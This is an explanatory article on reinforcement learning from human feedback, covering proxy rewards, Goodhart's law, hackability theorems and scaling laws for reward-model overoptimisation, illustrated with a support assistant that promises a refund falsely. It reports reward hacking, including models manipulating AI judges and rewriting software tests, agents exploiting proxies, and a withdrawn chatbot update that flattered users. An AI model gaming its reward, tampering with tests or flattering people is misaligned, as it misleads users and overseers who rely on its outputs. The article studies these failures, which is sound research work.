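# Reinforcement learning from human feedback when people are part of the system and the reward is a proxy

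## What is being optimised when people supply the reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare the system's outputs, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers first made the method work at scale on simulated robots and video games. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had trained its chatbot ChatGPT this way, and developers of leading language models have relied on it since.

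Developers cannot directly measure what a person wants from an answer, so in RLHF they train on a proxy, a score that measures something close to it. The people who supply the judgements may also use the system or work beside it all day, and then it can change them too. In that case, training optimises the person and the AI together.

### From a written reward to a learned one

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is its rule for picking actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching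 the heater on and off at random and, after many trials, settles on a sensible policy.

A designer can write the thermostat's reward in one line, but for a robot that should scramble an egg, a simple formula over its sensors will often reward behaviour nobody wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning the reward from people instead. (An earlier system, TAMER, had people score an agent's actions in 2008, but on much simpler tasks.) A rater watched two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. A neural network fitted a reward to these choices while the agent trained to raise the predicted reward. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although the agent never saw the real reward.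 With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips.

In the same paper, when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. Some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. They addressed this by continuing to ask people for comparisons as the agent changed.

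OpenAI researchers extended the method to language models in 2019. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version that became standard. They used it to turn the text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

### The procedure, with one support chat

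Suppose a company gives a support worker an AI assistant. When a customer writes in, the assistant drafts a reply, and the worker either sends it as is or edits it first. One customer writes in after paying the same bill twice. In the terms above, the customer's message is the situation, the draft is the action, and the policy is the probabilities the assistant gives to possible drafts.

Training begins with imitation. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to copy them, using about 13,000 prompts. In the next stage, the model produces several answers to one prompt and a contractor ranks them. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

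Suppose the assistant produces two drafts for the customer who paid twice. Draft A apologises warmly and promises that the refund will arrive automatically within five days. Draft B is curt and tells the customer to fill in a form. This company only gives refunds to customers who fill in the form, so A is wrong, but a rater who sees only the text can't know that.

The reward model has to turn such choices into scores. It is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, and the link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

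P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two drafts. The gap between them gives the predicted chance that a rater picks A, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance is about 73%. A gap of 2 would make it 88%, and a gap of 0 would make it 50%. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Over many thousands of pairs, reducing this penalty leads the model to give higher scores to the kinds of drafts raters tend to choose.

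The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so any two scores one point apart, such as 101.2 and 100.2, yield the same prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that comparisons can therefore reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level. A high score does not mean that a draft is good enough, since both drafts may be useless. The formula also cannot distinguish a crowd in which everyone wavers from one in which 73% firmly want A and 27% firmly want B.

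The last step is the reinforcement learning itself. The assistant drafts replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant's weights to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of response y to prompt x. The second penalises the trained policy π for moving away from the starting policy π_ref, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what raters have seen. KL divergence measures how far π has moved, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

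The best policy depends heavily on β. Suppose the starting policy writes A and B equally often and no other drafts are possible. Its average reward is 0.70. With β at 1, the best policy under the formula writes A 73% of the time. Always writing A would raise the reward to 1.2, but subtracting the divergence penalty of 0.69 leaves 0.51, which is worse than not training at all. With β at 0.2, the best policy writes A more than 99% of the time, so the assistant almost never writes B, even though the reward model predicts that about a quarter of raters would choose it.

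Judged by the raters' preferences, the method worked very well. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The contractors even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Four quantities that are easy to run together

At least four different things in this chat could go by the name of "quality".

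| Quantity | What it is in the chat about the double payment |
|---|---|
| What the customer needs (the true objective) | The money back, without having to write in again |
| How the customer rates the chat (user feedback) | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, given before any refund is due |
| What the reward model predicts (a proxy reward) | Which draft a paid rater would choose from the text alone |
| What the company counts (a business metric) | Chats closed without a transfer to a colleague |

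Draft A plausibly wins on the last three and fails on the first. The customer leaves content, the rater likes the tone, and the chat closes, but a week later the customer still has no refund. No one has lied, and only the worker who sent the draft without checking it may have been careless.

The InstructGPT paper is unusually open about these gaps. Its raters had not written the prompts and had to guess what the writers meant. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of the raters it had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other raters with just under 70%, so its scores approximated the judgements of raters who did not always agree. Ouyang and colleagues also note that a business customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

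The instructions given to raters also create a gap between the reward and what the researchers want. During training, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness first, but in the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The trained model also hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that they had caused this by telling raters to reward humility about what one knows.

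Optimising hard for any of the three measurable quantities can weaken its link to the first. This is the concern behind Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Three routes to a higher score

We can write the support desk's score as S(θ, h), where θ is the assistant's weights and h is the way people use it. Changing either θ or h can raise S, but only changing θ is training in the usual sense.

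In the standard set-up, each episode consists of one prompt, the model's response and the reward model's score. Training changes θ to maximise a sum that leaves out how the draft affects the customer's next message or the worker's habits. Those effects can still influence training indirectly, because developers often collect new comparisons as they go, and the people who supply them may by then have used the assistant for months.

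Staff also choose between finished versions. If the company tries eight versions of the assistant and keeps the one with the most thumbs-up, customers' approval has selected the weights, even though the trial doesn't change any of them. Ouyang and colleagues picked their final imitation-trained model by its reward-model score. They trained it for 16 passes over the data, although a standard check showed overfitting after the first, because both the reward score and human ratings kept improving. Such choices can matter as much as training. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that users had liked in trials, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

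The third route changes h and leaves θ fixed. The support worker learns which requests produce drafts that customers like, stops checking the warm ones, and perhaps asks for a rating only after the easy chats. Each habit raises the score. The InstructGPT project provides a small example. To give plain GPT-3 a fair chance, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put in front of its prompts, and the text with the highest reward-model score was chosen. They were optimising the score through their choice of words, with the model unchanged. Raters adapt as well. The project's contractors went through training, followed detailed written instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room, which presumably drew their judgements towards the researchers' own.

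### Does RLHF solve the problem or move it?

People who work on AI safety have argued for years about what RLHF achieves in outer alignment. Outer alignment means finding a reward such that a system that maximises it does what its makers want.

*Compendium of problems with RLHF*, an otherwise critical essay, summarises the case for the method: developers need a reward function but cannot write one by hand, so they let the AI learn it. The standard example is teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. Defenders add that learned rewards should be compared with the rewards people used before, and that a learned reward can be optimised further than a hand-written one before the results become strange.

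Critics answer that this changes who specifies the reward but leaves open what they specify. One contributor to the forum thread *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment?* called RLHF "just a fancy word for reinforcement learning" and said the real question, what people end up rewarding, was left undefined. Another guessed that it solves 80% of the problem but thought it could not help with tasks where people do not know the right answer. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, also criticise the lack of definitions. They quote Anthropic researchers who wanted a helpful and harmless model but mostly let crowdworkers interpret those words "as they see fit". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues grant that such feedback has improved language models but call it "woefully insufficient" for safety.

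In the 2017 experiments, human judgement helped when raters could see what success looked like. A simulated four-legged robot learned one task better from raters who had been told to favour an upright posture than from automatic labels computed from the task's true reward. In the driving game Enduro, raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, and the agent beat a standard algorithm that had access to the real score. But in the game Q*bert, agents trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because a clip of a second or two is too confusing to judge.

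So the critics and defenders of RLHF are both right, because it makes a large part of reward specification much easier without solving the whole problem. People still have to decide who judges, what the judges see and how long they get to look. For WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions with citations from the web, contractors worked from a 17-page manual and spent about ten minutes on each comparison, compared with a few seconds in 2017. For the support desk, it seems fairly clear that raters can teach the assistant to be polite and readable, but they cannot teach it which draft gets the money back unless someone shows them the refund policy. Even careful raters can miss a fault that the text conceals.

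### Human judgement mixed with automatic checks

Lambert describes RLHF as "just one piece of post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into a product. Much of the growth since 2024 has been in verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or by running tests on code. Some developers now use nothing else for their reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt had an unambiguous programmatic check, so there was no need for a reward model whose noise might swamp the signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, judges that preference tuning "shapes taste well and correctness poorly", and reports that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work.

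General assistants need both verifiable rewards and rewards based on human preference. The final stage of training for DeepSeek R1, the model that made verifiable rewards popular in 2025, used checked answers for reasoning problems and preference reward models for everything else. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on rule-checked instructions, tool use and human preference together in every stage of reinforcement learning. Its developers had found that training one skill alone often taught the model to exploit that skill's reward while it got worse at others.

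Human feedback also now comes less directly from humans. In the A.X K2 case, a language model judged the preference part. The RLHF stage in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses no new human labels, and an existing open reward model supplies every score. Lambert (2026), in the lecture slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says that much of what is called RLHF now uses AI feedback, though human preferences are still used.

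*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses the term semi-verifiable for cases that fall between matters of taste and answers that can be proved correct. An AI judge answers yes or no to each item on a list of criteria, each with a positive or negative weight. The reward is the sum of the weights for the criteria that are met, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. For the customer who paid twice, a developer might give 3 points for naming the form, 1 for an apology and −2 for promising an automatic refund. Draft A apologises and promises the refund, so it scores (1 − 2)/4, or −0.25. Draft B names the form, so it scores 3/4, or 0.75. This reverses the earlier ranking, because whoever wrote the list knew the refund policy.

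Combining the two signals is difficult because a reward model's scores have no natural scale. If the developer adds them to the checklist scores unchanged, both drafts total 0.95, so the weight given to each signal decides what the assistant learns to write. *FLOORA* (2026), a model that designs floor plans, combines automatic checks with a reward model trained on architects' rankings. Its developers rescale the reward model's scores before combining them with the checks, and test several scales to see which works.

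A reward can be verified exactly and still be a proxy. Lambert's slides describe a verifiable reward as exact, with no proxy objective, which is true when the reward checks the answer to a sum. But a program can also verify exactly that a chat closed without a transfer, and training an assistant on that check would still favour draft A.

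## When does a proxy reward stop tracking the true objective?

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Later writers restated this as Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Goodhart's law doesn't specify how far a measure can be optimised before it fails, or how bad the result will be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation does not advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. A company that trains a support assistant on a reward model could tolerate the weak form, which would only waste computing time, but the strong form would make the assistant worse while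 its score kept rising.

### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), which often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose the reward model's score for a draft is the draft's true quality plus a random error, perhaps because raters clicked in a hurry. The top-scoring drafts will then tend to be good drafts whose errors also raised their scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if quality and error are both normally distributed, the expected amount by which a draft's quality exceeds the average is the amount by which its score exceeds the average, multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). If the two variances are equal, a draft that scores 4 points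 above average has an expected quality only 2 points above average.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly harmless, because the draft with the highest score is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, ranks it as the easiest form to overcome, since anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only effect, true quality would never fall as the score rose, but in their experiments it did.

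In extremal failure, optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the true objective. If most of the answers raters compare are too short, the longer one usually wins, and the reward model may extend that pattern to lengths no rater has seen. Gao and colleagues had seen this problem in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, where trained models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. Sometimes the cause is a model that is too simple, and more data would help. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

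Causal failure can happen well inside the familiar range. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, even though adding words does not by itself add information. Raters could expose this fault by comparing two answers that contain the same facts at different lengths. This comparison would not help if length really did improve answers up to a point.

Adversarial failure involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. At the support desk, a bonus for thumbs-up clicks could lead workers to ask for ratings only after easy chats. If the company then trains the assistant on those ratings, the training data will be skewed toward easy chats.

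The model being trained can also be the adversary, by manipulating whatever scores it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulating AI judges and rewriting software tests among the known forms of reward hacking.

### Almost every proxy is hackable

Ideally, developers would have a proxy that they could raise without any risk of making things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this wish precise and proved that it is almost impossible to satisfy. In their definition, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

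J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Here J is the average total reward that a policy earns. Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no two such policies exist, the proxy and true rewards are an unhackable pair.

Two kinds of proxy pass this test easily. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same score, so no change of policy can raise the score, which also makes the proxy useless for training.

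In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a household values three clean rooms equally but rewards a cleaning robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must settle on a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, meaning that no change that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Rewarding only the attic would be hackable, because cleaning the attic alone would score higher than cleaning the other two rooms. But even the two-room proxy is hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the bedroom 90% of the time earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward.

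Language models also choose at random, since they sample their answers from a probability distribution. In the example of the customer who paid twice, suppose the assistant can ignore the question, send the curt but correct draft B, or send a new draft C that is both warm and correct.

| Reply | True value | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the question | 0 | 0 |
| Draft B, curt and correct | 0.8 | 0.3 |
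| Draft C, warm and correct | 1 | 1 |

The two columns rank the replies in the same order, but an assistant that always sends B gets a score of 0.3 and a true value of 0.8, while one that sends C 55% of the time and otherwise ignores the question gets 0.55 on both. Switching from the first assistant to the second raises the score but hurts customers. Some mix of replies will have this effect whenever B's position relative to the other two replies differs between the columns. To rule this out, the reward model would have to get every gap between replies right, up to a change of scale, which would make it equivalent to the true reward.

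The general proof uses the same idea. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so small changes to those frequencies can trade one outcome against another in any proportion. Skalse and colleagues show that over the set of all stochastic policies, only trivial and equivalent proxies are unhackable.

Even among policies that score close to the maximum, a higher score can come with a lower true value. Sending C 90% of the time and B otherwise gives a score of 0.93 and a true value of 0.98. Sending C 94% of the time and ignoring the rest gives 0.94 on both.

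When the set of policies is finite, there are always unhackable proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. This applies when a company picks one of eight finished versions of its assistant, but it does not mean that thumbs-up clicks are such a proxy.

The theorem proves that a bad step exists, but not that training will take it or that it would do much harm. In the table, the policy with the highest score, always sending C, is also the best policy for customers, so training that reached it would do no harm.

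Skalse and colleagues go further than the theorem supports when they conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized". They acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that developers had usually avoided reward hacking. Their advice to test a trained policy before releasing it is sensible whether or not their conclusion is right.

The theorem's assumptions fit human feedback reasonably well. It requires a finite set of situations and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action, and a chatbot meets both conditions if the situation includes all the text so far. The true objective is harder to fit, because whether the customer gets the refund isn't known until a week after the chat. The theorem also compares the proxy with one fixed true reward, so it does not cover people whose preferences change as they use the system. Still, no reward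 model fitted to a limited number of comparisons will get every gap right, so practically every reward model is hackable in this sense.

### When the proxy leaves something out

How large the loss can be depends on how the proxy is wrong. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit something people care about.

Suppose an assistant's answers have accuracy a and agreeableness b, and improving one eventually reduces the other, so that a + b = 10. People want both, and each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before, so the true value is √a + √b. The proxy reward is b alone.

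| Accuracy a | Agreeableness b (the proxy) | True value √a + √b |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Training on agreeableness works at first. The assistant starts out accurate but brusque, and moving from (9, 1) to (5, 5) raises both the proxy and the true value. After that, the assistant loses accuracy that people value more than the agreeableness it gains. By (1, 9) the true value is back to its starting level, and the last step to (0, 10) lowers it by another 0.84. The proxy rises steadily from 1 to 10, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have no reason to stop at 5.

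Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version for any number of attributes. If optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, as accuracy does here. They also give conditions under which the true value eventually falls below any given level. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can ensure. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall very low. The example does not meet the second condition, because accuracy cannot drop below 0 and the true value cannot drop below 3.16. An assistant can do worse than be uninformative, for instance by sending a customer's bank details to the wrong person, but the harm from one support chat is still limited.

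Complete omission is a strong assumption for human feedback, since raters do notice some errors. Suppose the proxy were w√a + √b, where w is the weight that raters' choices give to accuracy and the correct weight is 1. If w is one half, full optimisation ends at (2, 8), where the true value is 4.24, below the best possible value but above the starting value of 4. If w is one third, it ends at (1, 9), where the true value is 4 again. In this example, then, training does net harm only when raters give accuracy less than a third of its correct weight. But raters can't give any weight to a fact they never see. A rater who doesn't have the refund policy can't tell whether draft A's promise is true, so the proxy omits that attribute completely.

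The assumption of a fixed budget is also debatable. Draft C is both warm and correct, and a model that starts well short of what it could do can improve in both warmth and correctness at once. GPT-3 was probably in that position before RLHF, which may partly explain why the early results were so good. The trade-off is hard to avoid when a customer wants to hear something false.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study proxies that people revise along the way. A developer who checked the assistant at (5, 5) could stop there or add accuracy to the reward. They prove that regular revisions can guarantee improvement if each new proxy contains the attributes that matter most at that point. The system must also change slowly between checks and lower one attribute only when doing so raises another. Developers who collect fresh comparisons during RLHF do something similar, but if the new raters also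 lack the refund policy, the revised reward will have the same gap.

### Why a good correlation can fail

People usually adopt a proxy because it has correlated with what they wanted in the behaviour they have seen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build their definition of a hackable proxy on this correlation in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, which in RLHF is the model before reinforcement learning, and require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over that policy's behaviour. They call the proxy hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

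This standard is more useful than Skalse and colleagues' because some imperfect proxies can pass. The reward model in the three-reply table passes because the policy that maximizes it is also the best policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition and proves that a corrected proxy can meet it.

One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true reward is short journey times and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, which raised the average, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block ramps, so the correlation that made speed look like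 a good proxy didn't account for this behaviour.

A proxy can correlate strongly with true value and still reward very bad behaviour, because the correlation is an average over ordinary behaviour. Suppose that one in 10,000 replies from the untrained assistant promises an instant refund, and that such a reply scores 5 standard deviations above average with the reward model but is 5 below average in true value. A correlation is the average product of the two standardised scores, so these replies lower it by 25/10,000, or 0.0025, which is too small to notice in a correlation of 0.8. Yet a policy that always promised an instant refund would score 5 standard deviations above average on the proxy and 5 below average in true value.

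Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how badly things can go, with both gains in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is calculated by dividing the new frequency of each action by its old frequency, averaging these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracting 1. If the new policy always promises instant refunds and the base policy did so once in 10,000 times, χ² is 9,999. With r at 0.8, the square-root term is then 60, far more than the proxy gain of 5, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

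They therefore propose training on the expression in the brackets. It is zero for the base policy, so any policy that makes it positive is certain to improve on the base policy. The closer r is to 1, the smaller the penalty. The usual KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, which is about 9 here, so it does much less to discourage replies that the base model almost never wrote.

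They also penalize differences from the base policy in the situations reached, not only in the actions taken. In a diabetes simulator, a policy rewarded for saving money on insulin gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Each action looked normal, but over time the patient's blood glucose moved far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on the actions left the true reward at about −73,400, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600. A χ² penalty on both situations and actions raised it to about −47,600. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, comparing actions alone is the same as comparing both, but the two differ over long conversations, where slightly more flattery in each reply could add up in the same way.

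For RLHF, the evidence that a χ² penalty works better than a KL penalty is weak. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37 on the large model. Training without a penalty cut this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94. The penalties clearly helped, but the 0.13 gap between them is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs. The large model was also only a better proxy, and the researchers did not train on it directly as a benchmark because they found that policies could hack it too.

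The guarantee depends on knowing r, which is hard to measure with human feedback. A developer can measure how well the reward model agrees with raters on ordinary replies. But measuring how well it agrees with what customers need would require following up with a sample of them to find out whether they got their money back. If raters consistently prefer replies like draft A, this second correlation could even be negative, and the theorem would not apply.

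### When rare errors defeat the KL penalty

Most RLHF still uses the KL penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether this penalty can limit the harm from a faulty reward model. They treat the reward as the true value plus an error, and the answer depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the severity of Goodhart's law in general also depends on this.

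An error distribution is light-tailed if the chance of an error above a given size falls at least exponentially as that size grows, as it does for the bell curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance falls more slowly, so very large errors are rare but not negligible.

Suppose ordinary replies score around 0, but a fault in the reward model gives 1,000 points to one reply in a million. A policy that writes such a reply once in every hundred raises its average reward by about 10, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.08. If instead one reply in a trillion scores a million points, a policy that writes such a reply once in every 100,000 also gains about 10, with a divergence of only 0.00015.

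With a heavy tail, there is always a rarer and larger error to exploit. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can therefore get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original policy. Their outputs are otherwise almost unchanged, so their average true value barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though it is the weak form in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, since the policy ends up no better than it started. A χ² penalty would work better in this example because it is about 100 for both policies, so moving to rarer errors does not reduce the penalty.

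This trick fails when errors are light-tailed. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 1,000 has a probability of roughly e^(−500,000), and producing such an error in one reply out of a hundred would mean a divergence of about 5,000. The way to reach a very high score with the least divergence is then to produce replies that are both good and somewhat overrated, as with the hurried raters earlier. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

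The heavy-tail result, like that of Skalse and colleagues, is about which policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase reward and divergence together than to find the policies the heavy-tail result describes.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores were close to a bell curve on text written by a chat model, but harder to interpret on random strings. In a search for unusually high-scoring strings, the best one scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's usual level, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13. That is reassuring for these two models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

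Whether this problem can arise also depends on the source of the reward. Training directly on clicks cannot cause it, because a thumbs-up is worth 1 and its absence 0. Rewards based on sales can have a heavy tail, since a single order may be worth thousands of ordinary ones. Capping the reward would remove the tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can distort the goal when the extremes matter. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

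Independence is the less plausible assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. They show that light-tailed errors are not enough without it. In their counterexample, the reward model makes large errors on replies of middling quality and none on very good or very bad ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go to overrated middling replies, and selecting for even higher scores does not find excellent ones.

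This may explain an apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues, who found that true quality fell under heavy optimisation. That should not happen if reward models' errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, though they also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. The support desk example shows such dependence, because Draft A's false promise raises the error by pleasing the rater and lowers the true value by costing the customer the refund.

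## How much optimisation can a model of human ratings bear?

Finding the point where true quality starts to fall would require collecting many human ratings repeatedly as a model trains. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this by using a large reward model in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as true quality and studied smaller reward models as proxies for it.

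The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised against each proxy in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. The second was reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF.

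With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Of 100 answers, a sentence about a tornado had the highest proxy score, 0.90, and its gold score was −0.34.

### The shape of the curve

Averaged over many questions, the results followed two simple formulas. Let R be the gain in gold score over the starting policy and d the square root of the KL divergence from it. Then

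best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They attribute β mostly to extremal failure.

For best-of-n, the divergence in nats is log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25.

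| Answers sampled (n), roughly | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Six samples give three quarters of the best possible gain. The gain peaks at about 147 samples, and with 24 million the selected answer would be no better than the first one the model wrote. In general, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

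A KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain, so its gold score rose and then fell at higher KL values. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

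Larger reward models could bear more optimisation. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, but β shrank as they grew, so the peak is higher and comes later. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

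Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher score, but their scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

### What a gold model cannot show

In this design, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. With 30,000 samples, the winning answer to the question about holes was a sentence about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the sponge answer. A person would surely call the pothole answer wrong, but it counts as the best answer in the experiment.

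The curves therefore measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its training data. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up does not capture how labels can also depart from what people want. If the gold model gave draft A a high score, more replies like it would count as progress in the experiment. People can also tire, or come to trust an assistant after months of use, while the gold model stays fixed. If optimisation also makes answers more persuasive, the quality that matters to customers could peak earlier than any gold curve suggests.

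Most of the later experiments share this limit, because another model does the final judging. We can learn much more from them about how reward models fail than about how people fail.

### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

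√(min{log M, K})

If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of m answers is on average about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so even a perfect reading of them cannot identify anything better than the best of 2M, which is on average about √(2 log(2M)) standard deviations above the mean. A policy that stays within K nats of its starting point also cannot gain more than √(2K) standard deviations. The smaller of the two limits applies.

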